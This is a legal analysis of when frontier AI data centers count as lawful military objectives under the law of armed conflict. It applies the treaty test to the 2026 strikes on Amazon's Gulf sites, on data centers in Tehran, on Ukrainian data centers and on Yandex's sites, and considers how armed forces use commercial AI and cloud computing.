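# Frontier AI data centers as lawful military objectives under the law of armed conflict

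## What does the law ask before a data center may be attacked?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how states and armed groups may fight. It restricts violence to what weakens the enemy's military strength and protects people who take no part in the fighting. It does not outlaw war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have charged with spreading knowledge of these rules, lists among the law's inherent limits that it "does not prohibit the use of violence".

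The law of armed conflict divides buildings, machines and other things into military objectives, which an attacker may strike, and civilian objects, which are everything else and which nobody may target. The large computing sites that train and run advanced AI must be one or the other, and the question became a practical one when states struck several data centers during 2026. The main written source of these rules dates from 1977, but the rules are general enough to cover data centers. One of the first legal analyses of the strikes, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (March 2026), treats a data center as an "object" in the ordinary legal sense and applies the usual tests to it.

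### Inside a frontier AI data center

A frontier AI data center is a site with enough specialized chips to train or run the most capable AI models. From outside, it looks like a group of very large warehouses. Its halls are lined with racks, which are tall metal cabinets full of servers. The servers contain the chips, mostly graphics processors or similar hardware. Fast cables link the chips so that many thousands can work on one calculation. Optical fiber connects the site to its users and to other data centers.

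Much of a data center site is devoted to power and cooling. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so the halls depend on pumps, chillers and often a water supply. Power comes in through a substation, from the grid or from generators on the grounds, with batteries and more generators as backup. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the biggest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. An attacker could therefore shut down such a site in several ways, some of which would leave all the chips intact.

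The chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly processing a huge body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large run can occupy a site for weeks or months, and it produces a set of files that the owner can copy and move elsewhere. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Distance matters more for inference because data take time to travel. Just Security identifies this delay, known as latency, as the main obstacle to using AI in very time-sensitive military operations, and it is why armed forces try to bring computing close to where they need it. The same chips can often do either job, and a satellite photograph of the roof is unlikely to show which one they are doing.

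### When the law starts to apply

According to the ICRC's *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), an international armed conflict exists as soon as one state resorts to armed force against another, even if neither declares war or admits to being in one. The fighting need not be intense or mutual, so a one-sided attack on another state's territory, population or infrastructure is enough. If a state at peace with its neighbour struck a data center there with a single drone, that strike would trigger the law of armed conflict.

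To start an armed conflict, the force must be a hostile act by a state, so a mistake does not count, and neither does sabotage by private persons acting on their own. Selling weapons to one side does not make the seller a party to the conflict. Experts generally accept that a cyber operation with physical effects like those of a bomb would start an armed conflict, but the ICRC regards the law as unsettled where the operation only disables digital infrastructure. It is therefore unclear whether a state that shut down a foreign AI site through its software, without physically damaging anything, would have started an armed conflict.

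Fighting between a state and an armed group has a higher threshold for counting as an armed conflict. The group must have some organisation, and the violence must reach a certain intensity, which a single attack is extremely unlikely to do. An international armed conflict lasts until military operations have generally closed with some permanence, so a shaky ceasefire doesn't suspend the rules. No central authority announces that an armed conflict has begun or ended, so the parties must work out for themselves which law governs their operations. The ICRC also makes its own assessment.

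### Why aggressor and victim face the same rules

A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. Its main rules are in the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. These rules do not determine which targets a state may attack under the law of armed conflict, which applies equally to an invader and its victim.

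Whether an attack complies with the law of armed conflict does not depend on whether the attacking state had a right to go to war. If a state invades another without justification, its airstrike on an army command post can still comply with the law of armed conflict, although the invasion remains illegal. If the defender bombs a data center that serves only the invader's shops and schools, it violates the law of armed conflict even though it is acting in self-defence.

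According to the ICRC, the two bodies of law are separate because they have different aims. One exists to keep the peace between states, and the other to protect the victims of armed conflict, whoever began it. The separation also has a practical reason, which is that nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself, so rules that applied only to the aggressor would have no effect in practice.

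### Who is bound by treaty, and who by custom

The main targeting rules for wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Every state has joined the Conventions, but several of the states most likely to attack or host AI data centers have not joined the Protocol.

The official record, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949*, listed 174 parties in April 2025. China and the United Arab Emirates joined in 1983, Bahrain in 1986, Russia (then the Soviet Union) in 1989 and Ukraine in 1990. The United States and Iran signed on 12 December 1977 but never ratified, so the treaty's targeting rules do not bind them as treaty rules. Israel is not listed. A July 2026 copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August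 1949* shows the same position for all eight states.

The Protocol applies only between states that have joined it, so it applies between Russia and Ukraine. It does not apply between Iran and the two Gulf states, even though both Gulf states have joined it, and it would not apply between the United States and China. Those cases are governed by customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice accepted as law, whether or not they have joined a treaty.

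Whether a state has joined the Protocol makes little difference to the definition of a military objective. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes the Protocol's definition as customary law binding on all states. The United States uses the same words. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, records that the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, recited the definition in 2016 as customary law for conflicts with armed groups. But the United States interprets some of those words more broadly than most states do, which matters a good deal for commercial sites.

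Treaty and custom differ most clearly on reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. The Protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects outright, but the United States disputes that this ban is also customary law. Even without the ban, custom would allow few reprisals because its conditions are strict. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (July 2026), the state must first demand that the violations stop, exhaust other means, give a warning, keep its response proportionate and take the decision at a very senior level. Only the victim of the original violation may respond, and only against the state responsible, so a government that objects to American conduct could not take reprisals against a data center in Kuwait.

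### The two-part test

Article 52(1) of the Protocol defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives. The ICRC concedes that defining civilian objects directly, and treating the rest as military, would have suited the spirit of the law better. But most objects become military objectives because of how someone uses them, so no list of civilian objects would stay accurate. Labels such as "critical" or "essential" therefore have no effect at this stage. There is also no third category for "dual-use" objects, the usual term for those that serve both soldiers and civilians.

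Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. First, the object must, by its "nature, location, purpose or use", make "an effective contribution to military action". Second, its "total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization" must offer the attacker "a definite military advantage". The attacker must judge this "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

The first part lists four ways an object can contribute. Nature is what the object is, so a warplane is a military objective even when parked. Location is where it stands, as with a bridge on the enemy's only supply route. Use is what it does now, for instance a storage tank holding diesel for army trucks. Purpose here means intended future use, as with a school that the enemy has ordered its troops to occupy next week.

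France applied the four terms to computing in a 2019 position that CCDCOE reproduces. Military workstations and command networks count by nature, and the places from which cyberattacks come count by location. Other networks count by purpose if their military use is foreseeable and by use if it is actual. A data center that a defence ministry built for its own command systems would presumably count by nature, but a commercial one would not. Just Security argues that civilian infrastructure has no inherent military character, in response to a manual on air and missile warfare that had listed oil installations and main transport routes as objectives by nature. The status of a commercial AI site will therefore normally depend on its use and purpose. Unlike nature, these can lapse, so an owner can recover the site's protection by ending the military work.

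The contribution can be indirect. The ICRC notes general agreement that weapons factories qualify, and even the mines that supply them. But the contribution must be real, and it must be to *military* action.

The word "military" matters just as much in the second part, because economic loss or a frightened public is not a military advantage. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission made this less clear when it wrote that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a conflict. A Just Security article objects that this reasoning removes "military" from the phrase. The objection seems right, because almost any strike that is painful enough puts pressure on a government. On the stricter reading, a state could not bomb an AI site just to set back a rival's technology industry in the hope that the rival's leaders would then negotiate.

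Both parts of the test must be met. A bridge on the enemy's supply road makes a contribution, but destroying it may offer no definite advantage if the attacker has already brought down the next bridge along. It is less clear how often the second part decides a case. According to Just Security's July analysis, the second part should follow readily from the first in typical cases, and its main value is in returning objects to civilian status once military use ends. According to the March analysis, the threshold for a contribution is fairly low, and the advantage carries more weight.

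An object must qualify as a military objective under present circumstances, since any object could serve an army someday. The ICRC points out that without this requirement the distinction between civilian and military would be void. The requirement is unusually hard to apply to data centers. A data center can drop one customer's work and take on another's in minutes, whereas a fuel depot takes days to fill or empty, with trucks at the gate. Good intelligence about a data center may therefore become outdated very quickly.

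The test also applies to each object separately. An attacker may not declare the enemy's energy sector a military objective and then attack its power stations one by one, and by the same logic it may not treat the enemy's "AI sector" this way. This holds even when the objects share a name or a fence. In Just Security's example of a fuel depot with several tanks, only the tanks that serve the military are candidates for attack. On an AI campus with six separate halls and a substation, the attacker must apply the test to each hall and to the substation.

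Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, an object that normally serves civilians must be presumed civilian if doubt remains about its status. These rules apply to objects in enemy hands. If an army has captured a data center and wants to destroy it before retreating, a different rule applies, which the ICRC summarizes as a ban on destruction unless the necessities of the conflict imperatively demand it.

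### The order of the questions

An attacker must first determine whether the data center is a military objective at the time of the attack. If it is not, the attack is unlawful, however carefully the attacker carries it out.

If the data center is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, by considering other targets, weapons and times of day. Under the proportionality rule, the attacker must then estimate the civilian deaths, injuries and damage still expected, and call off the attack if they would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Some objects, including hospitals and dams, also have special protection.

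Article 57 of the Protocol puts precautions before proportionality. The attacker must verify the target, choose the means and methods, and then refrain if the expected harm is excessive. Many accounts, including those of Just Security and the ICRC, mention proportionality first, but the Protocol's order is more workable because a commander cannot estimate the harm from a strike before knowing which weapon will hit which part of the site, and when. If the expected harm is excessive, the planners look for a less harmful way to strike or give up the target.

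The law judges an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand, so a strike may have been lawful when the commander ordered it even if the results were terrible. Striking a civilian target can be unlawful even if nobody is killed. Violations are hard for outsiders to establish because they need to know what the defender was doing in the building and what the attacker believed about it. The ICRC observes that neither side publishes this information or has any duty to. Careful investigators therefore tend to reach only tentative conclusions about a particular attack.

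## Which data centers have states struck, and how did they justify it?

States struck commercial data centers in two wars in 2026. Iran hit Amazon sites in the Gulf from 1 March, and missiles reportedly hit data centers in Tehran later that month. In September Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers, and in October Ukraine attacked three sites belonging to Yandex, one of Russia's leading technology companies. The attackers variously said that the sites served enemy forces, that they wanted to find out whether the sites did, and that the enemy had attacked data centers first.

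### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several neighbouring states. On 1 March, according to Just Security, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. The Intercept (2026) attributes the strikes to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and calls them the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history.

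Amazon said drones hit its UAE sites directly, while a nearby strike damaged its site in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. If Iran was aiming at something else in Bahrain, it did not attack the data center, and the legal question is whether it should have expected the damage and whether that damage was excessive. Nobody outside Iran seems to know whether the data center was the target.

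The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. In each region, Amazon runs several "availability zones", separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so that customers can switch if one fails. Drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE, so this arrangement helped much less than usual. The strikes disrupted about 60 cloud services. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, lists a taxi and delivery platform and two payment companies among the businesses affected, and reports that Amazon expected full restoration to take months.

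An overview from Georgia Tech cites a *Financial Times* report that a drone struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain on 1 April. Iranian state media claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai on 2 April.

Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That purpose can't justify an attack, because the attacker must establish whether a site is a military objective before striking it. Iran may have hoped to see which military systems failed afterwards, but it would still have attacked the sites without knowing their status.

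According to Just Security's March analysis, Iran more likely suspected that the United States or its other enemies were using the sites. The suspicion had some basis, since Amazon is one of four companies that won a large US military cloud contract. But a contract with the company isn't enough to make a data center a lawful target, because the particular building must serve the military. US rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on US military premises, so they are unlikely to store it in a commercial data center in the Gulf. Running AI for nearby forces is more plausible, because it benefits from being close to its users. No public evidence shows that any military used these sites for either purpose.

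According to Just Security, how strongly an attacker must suspect that a target is military depends partly on the target's value, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. An attacker that strikes with too little certainty violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If the Amazon sites did no military work and were not about to do any, Iran attacked civilian objects.

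Iranian threats then extended to whole companies. Ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim named around 30 sites connected with Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, and said that companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. On 31 March state media threatened a longer list of companies, including Apple, Intel and Dell.

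Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejects this reasoning in its account of attacks on Dubai's financial district, stating that American ownership or ties do not in themselves make a company a military objective. That account concerns consultancies and investment firms, but the same principle applies to cloud companies. Iran's statements about its targets also conflict. The government told Human Rights Watch that it was targeting US military bases and facilities, but an IRGC general had said that Iran would hit "all economic centers in the region".

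### The strikes in Tehran

Data centers in Iran also came under attack. Georgia Tech cites a *Jerusalem Post* report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. SMEX, relying on civil society reports, says US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC.

Neither account includes an official justification, so there is little reasoning to assess against the law. A strike on a data center that ran the IRGC's command systems would be easy to justify. A strike on the bank is harder to justify, because state ownership does not make a building military. The attacker would need to know of some military work on those servers, and wanting to disrupt Iranian banking would not be enough.

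### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centers

From 23 September to 8 October, Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies, some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The 23 September attack also disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukrainian officials cited in Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026).

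Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers handled "the processing and transmission of intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. This is a proper legal justification in form, because processing intelligence for an army is an effective contribution to military action, and stopping it would normally offer a definite military advantage. But the ministry described the data centers as a group, and the law requires a finding about each one.

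Two commentators in Российская газета, the Russian government's newspaper, gave more detail but no evidence. In *Цифровой нокаут* (2026), the military commentator Yuri Knutov connected the strikes with Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that uses AI to analyse data from satellites, drones and intercepted signals. By his account, the data passed through intermediate servers in Kyiv to a main data center abroad. In *Цифровой фронт* (2026), Alexei Leonkov described the Kyiv sites as a single combat control center that only formally provided mobile and internet service.

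These two descriptions would lead to somewhat different legal arguments, because destroying the only command center would bring a large military advantage, while destroying a relay might bring a small one if Ukraine could send the same data by another route. The Knutov article also claims that Russia destroyed half of Ukraine's working data centers. That is hard to reconcile with careful target selection, which would have required good evidence of military use at every site.

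Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said instead that Russia wanted to interrupt the flow of information about incoming missiles and drones, according to Ракурс's *Россия ударила по дата-центрам, чтобы прервать уведомления о воздушных угрозах, заявил Сибига*. Cutting off that information would bring no military advantage if it reached only civilians taking shelter. If it also helped air defence crews, the servers carrying it would contribute to military action, but Russia would still have to weigh the danger to people who no longer received warnings.

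Meduza reports that many people see the strikes as part of a wider effort to put pressure on Ukrainians and wreck their economy. The law of armed conflict does not count that as a military advantage. *The Kerch Strait Bridge Attack, Retaliation, and International Law*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, gives an older example of a commander seeking to put pressure on civilians. The air commander in NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia said he would have cut Belgrade's power and water and destroyed its main bridges on the first night, so that leading citizens would ask Slobodan Milošević why the war was happening. He was criticized for this, and the article considers the criticism legally correct.

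Russia was still attacking data centers in December. Its Defense Ministry announced a strike on one in Dnipro, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости's *Россия ударила по ЦОДу и логистическим центрам на Украине* (2026). The next day the ministry announced a strike on another in the Vyshhorod district near Kyiv, which it said served Ukraine's forces, according to 第一财经's *俄国防部称打击乌数据中心、无人机工厂及船只* (2026), a Chinese report.

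### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine struck three of Yandex's six Russian data centers in less than a week in October. On the night of 7–8 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire at the data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and the company shut the site down. A second attack damaged part of a data center in Kaluga on 9 October, and a third closed the Vladimir site that weekend.

The strikes on Sasovo and Vladimir are the closest case so far to an attack on frontier AI computing. Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers, two in Sasovo (Lyapunov and Chervonenkis) and one in Vladimir (Galushkin). But these are not frontier sites by current standards. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to between 101st and 200th, partly because sanctions made it hard to upgrade. The three struck sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly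 an eighth of what Colossus 2 has for its computing equipment alone. As of 12 October, Yandex had not disclosed whether the supercomputers survived.

It is also unclear whether Ukraine was aiming at the supercomputers, at least in the first attack. The Sasovo data center occupies former premises of the Sasta machine-tool plant, and the drones hit the plant's grounds. Sasta reportedly provides a production base for defence enterprises, so it may itself have been a military objective. Meduza could not tell whether Ukraine meant to hit the plant or the data center. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir, and President Volodymyr Zelensky's subsequent remarks, make it much more likely that the data centers were the target.

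Yandex Cloud had around 64,000 customers, and the effects on civilians included trouble with payments, taxis and email across Russia. Meduza (2026) also reports problems with continuous glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes, and failed taxi and food orders in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. By 23 October, Ukrainian drones had also struck a data center of the bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Damaging a country's AI capabilities gives a military advantage only to the extent that its armed forces depend on them.

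Zelensky justified the strikes by saying, "We always respond in kind." He added that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centers and was still doing so. He later said there was less hatred on social media because the strikes had left fewer Russian bots. That may be true, as cybersecurity experts saw Russian bot traffic fall by about half, but this side effect does not show that the buildings struck contributed to military action.

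A few months earlier, in the summer, Ukraine had instead justified its strikes on warehouses in Russia by how the warehouses were used. Zelensky said that they supplied sanctioned parts for drones and navigation equipment, according to Just Security's July analysis. Evidence could confirm or refute that claim, whereas "in kind" describes what Russia did and leaves open what the Yandex servers were doing.

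Those earlier strikes hit the online retailer Wildberries. As part of the same campaign, Ukraine announced an operation against the retailer's payment systems and contact centers, which had nothing to do with drone parts. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* infers from this that Ukraine was targeting the enterprise as a whole. Ukraine may have targeted Yandex in the same way, since it struck three of the company's data centers within days, but each site might have had its own military customer.

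### Retaliation and belligerent reprisals

A retaliatory motive does not decide whether a target is lawful. If a data hall in Vladimir processed drone footage for the Russian army, Ukraine could strike it in retaliation without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects. The only possible exception to that rule for a hall that did nothing for the army would be a belligerent reprisal, which must meet strict conditions.

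To justify its strikes on Yandex as reprisals, Ukraine would first have to show that Russia's strikes were unlawful, which they would not be if Russia had hit only military objectives. Ukraine would also have had to give a warning, and Zelensky's remark came too late to warn of the first strike on Yandex. Proportionality is probably the easiest condition to meet, given how many Ukrainian data centers Russia had damaged. Ukraine's purpose would also have to be stopping Russia's violations, and "we responded" sounds as much like retaliation as like pressure to stop.

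Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, bans reprisals against civilian objects, so a reprisal against one would violate the Protocol even if it met every other condition. The ban protects people who had no part in the original violation, such as a Yandex customer who can't pay for food after a strike. It also prevents each side from using the other's violations to justify its own. Ukraine can therefore defend the Yandex strikes only by showing that the sites were military objectives.

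The treaty ban does not bind Iran, but a reprisal argument for the Amazon strikes would still fail because the UAE and Bahrain had not bombed Iran. If Iran's complaint was that the United States and Israel had no right to go to war, that is a matter of *jus ad bellum* and cannot justify a belligerent reprisal.

Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine four international legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise. Writing for the pro-Kremlin outlet ANNA News, Коледа (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, attributes to them the view that Ukraine's strikes may conflict with the law because Ukraine had not confirmed any military use of the sites. In her headline, she drops the "may" and states that Ukraine is violating international law. Her summary is a poor guide to the two professors' overall conclusions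 because it leads with Ukraine's conduct alone, although they wrote about both countries.

The argument in that summary is only partly sound. A lack of public proof does not make a strike unlawful, but the law required Ukraine to have grounds for regarding each site as a military objective when it attacked. Retaliation is not such a ground. The same requirement applies to Russia, which asserted military use without proving it.

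### Have the strikes changed the law?

Customary law forms from practice that states accept as law, so repeated attacks on data centers could in principle widen the range of lawful targets. But the official explanations give little support for such a change. Russia's Defense Ministry consistently claims that the sites serve Ukraine's armed forces, and Iranian television also referred to support for the enemy's military. A government that defends a strike this way relies on the existing test of military use, even if its factual claim is false.

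The Tasnim list comes closest to claiming more broadly that technology companies become targets by doing business with an enemy. But a news agency's threat is weak evidence of a state's legal position, and Iran's formal reply to Human Rights Watch referred only to military bases and facilities. Zelensky's remark may mean either that Ukraine considers attacks on data centers unlawful and was responding to a violation, or that it considers such attacks an ordinary part of this war.

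The strikes also cannot show how much military use states think is enough to make a data center a lawful target. If Russia hit a data center that gave most of its capacity to Ukrainian intelligence, that would be an ordinary application of the test. If the Ukrainian army rented only a few servers there, the same strike would suggest that Russia takes a much broader view of what may be attacked. If the army had never used the building, the strike would be a violation. Companies and armed forces hold the customer records that could distinguish these cases, and they have strong reasons to keep them secret.

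## When does military use make an AI data center a target?

If an attacker obtained a data center's customer records, and the records showed current work that met both parts of the test, the data center would be a military objective by use, no matter how many civilian customers it also had.

### Work that contributes to military action

In a March analysis for Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt say they think a data center is clearly a military objective if it stores and processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or powers military AI. They think the opposite is true of one that only holds personnel records for civilian government employees with no role in military capabilities, such as park rangers in the US Army Corps of Engineers.

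The clearest AI case is inference for troops in the field. An intelligence analyst sends drone images to a model running in a data center, the model picks out vehicles that look like rocket launchers, and the analyst passes their positions to the artillery. The data center contributes to military action for as long as it handles such requests. Training can contribute too, for instance if engineers retrain the model on last week's images after the enemy changes its camouflage.

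According to Klonowska and Schmitt, an attacker can't treat a data center as a military objective merely because it trained a model before armed forces deployed that model. At an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana, 500,000 chips helped to build Anthropic's model Claude, which American forces reportedly used to speed up their airstrikes on Iran. The Intercept asked whether this made the site like a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer visiting at Harvard, replied that it depends on what the site is doing when the bomb hits. If it is training the model that the armed forces use at that time, for example to classify objects better, it could be a target. The comparison with a bomb factory is partly misleading, because an army at war needs the factory to keep producing but can copy a finished model and run it without the site that trained it.

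Lawyers differ over how close the connection to the fighting must be. The Pentagon's law of war manual, quoted by Klonowska and Schmitt, does not require the contribution to be "direct" or "proximate". A study group of the International Law Association requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Finding targets for artillery would meet either standard, but office work is harder to classify. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, who expects AI to help with a lot of paperwork, such as filling out forms and formatting talking points. A model that formats talking points for a budget hearing contributes nothing to military action, but the same model does contribute when it schedules spare parts for combat aircraft, because military action includes the logistics behind the fighting,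 according to Just Security's July analysis.

A facility can make an effective contribution to military action however small the military share of its use. The July analysis gives the example of a power plant that supplies a command post. The plant makes an effective contribution even if civilians use the overwhelming majority of its output, and the same must be true of a data center with a few racks of military servers.

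Most lawyers then regard the whole building as the military objective. A minority, whose view the July analysis supports, think the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and strike only the part in military use. This may make little difference in an attack on an AI hall with bombs or drones, since fire, water and loss of cooling affect equipment well beyond the racks the weapon hits. It matters more for a cyber operation that could shut down selected servers.

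### Why a contract with the armed forces is not enough

As with the Gulf sites, a data center is a military objective only if that building itself is used for military work. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that Amazon has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries. If Amazon's Pentagon contract made all of them military objectives, an enemy of the United States could bomb a building that had only ever hosted online shops.

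Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a center supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is targetable. This is right if the servers in that center do the military work, but not if the center's owner signed the contract and does the work somewhere else.

A contract is still useful evidence because an attacker can use it to identify companies to investigate. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, give contracts more weight in *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Articles of War, 2026). They think a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show that the enemy intends to use that equipment later, which concerns its purpose rather than its present use.

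### Which armed forces use commercial AI, and where?

The Pentagon's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on it in December 2022 and compete for individual orders, up to a total of $9 billion. They had received more than $3 billion in orders by the time officials were preparing a successor, according to DefenseScoop. The Department of the Navy (2026) says the contract covers work at every classification level.

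Some orders are close to military operations. Amazon won a $398 million order to provide "off-premise" cloud services, presumably hosted outside the agency's own buildings, to the Missile Defense Agency for two and a half years, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). If an Amazon data center helps run missile defenses, it makes an effective contribution to military action, but the award details don't identify a building. JWCC's successor will also let smaller approved cloud companies sell to the Pentagon, according to a notice on FedOps, so military work may spread to many more sites.

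The Pentagon also buys AI models directly. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, military intelligence and logistics, and those prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks.

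In May 2026 the War Department, the current administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on those networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had the necessary security authorization. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes the company's classified deployment as "cloud-only" and rules out "edge devices", meaning computers in or near the equipment that uses them. OpenAI's models therefore do this work in data centers, not inside drones or vehicles.

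Anthropic was missing from the May list because it had insisted on limits to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had rejected those limits. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. All the work on Maven, the Palantir system, had moved months earlier, and its users were trying ChatGPT and Grok instead. A data center that ran Claude for Maven could have been a military objective in March and a civilian object by September, with no visible change to the building.

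The Pentagon's own AI platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). With that many users, it almost certainly handles some logistics or planning as well as paperwork, so a data hall running it would probably make an effective contribution, at least under the looser American wording.

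Other armed forces have similar arrangements. Moffet and Travers describe a British battlefield network called StormCloud, which Microsoft and Amazon have helped to develop since 2021, and a NATO deal with Google Cloud from November 2025. The location is partly public in Israel's case. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in the autumn of 2025. Storing intercepts for an intelligence unit is a clear example of an effective contribution, although the location in a third country raises separate legal problems.

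Most of the locations where this work is done are secret, but some are known. According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves two groups of data centers for the Pentagon alone, one in Des Moines, Iowa, and the other in Northern Virginia. Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon also runs facilities exclusively for the Pentagon but doesn't disclose where they are. Google is a harder case because the Pentagon uses both Google's ordinary public cloud and separate networks with no internet connection.

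An Amazon spokesperson did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the sites Iran struck held American military work, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the sites could have held some contractor data, but no classified or sensitive military operations. Bahrain's government had moved about 85% of its data to Amazon's facilities in the country. That data could include defense ministry files, or only civilian records such as tax records and school registers.

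Even the provider may not know what its customers are doing. The Intercept reports that Google executives worried internally that they wouldn't be able to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud services. So an attacker who obtained a provider's records might find only a customer's name and how much computing it used.

### Is there any advantage if the work can move elsewhere?

The second part of the test requires a definite military advantage, which the Pentagon's manual defines as "concrete and perceptible". The advantage need not be immediate, but according to the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, an attack that offers only "potential or indeterminate advantages" is not legitimate.

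There seems to be an easy argument against almost any strike on a cloud data center. If the army's work resumes at another site within minutes, destroying the building gives the attacker no military advantage.

Klonowska and Schmitt disagree. They think attacking a data center that holds military data still offers a definite advantage when other centers hold the same data, though a limited one. A limited advantage can justify only limited civilian harm, so redundancy matters when assessing proportionality. Alcala and Nasu are more doubtful that such a target qualifies as a military objective. For example, they say that destroying a server with sensitive military satellite images might not provide the necessary advantage if the same images are stored in several places. They say the same of specialized computers, however valuable, if the enemy has several alternatives.

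Alcala and Nasu seem right about stored files. If five sites hold the same archive and any of them can supply it instantly, losing one copy hardly affects the army, so the attacker's advantage is hard to call concrete and perceptible.

Computing capacity is different because two users can't have the same chip at the same time. Suppose ten equal sites have 100 units of capacity between them. If customers use 80 units, the provider can lose a site and still do all the work with the remaining 90. If customers use 95, losing a site stops 5 units of work. But the army may well have priority, so the provider would drop civilian customers first. The attack would then disrupt civilians without reducing the army's computing, which supports Alcala and Nasu's position.

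Military work is also harder to move than ordinary cloud work. Classified data can only go to a site with the right security authorization, so an army may have two or three alternatives where a retailer has dozens. Gorman also points out that international fiber routes are few, and that damage to them could make it difficult to shift computing to another region. Even a successful transfer takes time, and while losing target recognition for six hours might not matter in a quiet week, it could matter a great deal on the first night of an offensive.

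For these reasons, Klonowska and Schmitt have the better general rule for AI computing, except where the replacement is immediate and complete. Their approach also avoids an odd result. If an army split its work between two sites that could each do all of it, Alcala and Nasu's doubt might protect both sites, even though destroying both would hurt the army. An attacker planning to strike both on the same night should be able to count the combined effect.

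According to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026), Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia's policies and Western sanctions concentrated such systems in Russian data centers. Military computing may be organized differently. If it follows the same pattern, destroying a data center that serves the Russian army would tend to give Ukraine a larger advantage than Russia would get from an equivalent strike, because Russia could move the work elsewhere less easily.

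### Could AI revenue make a data center a target?

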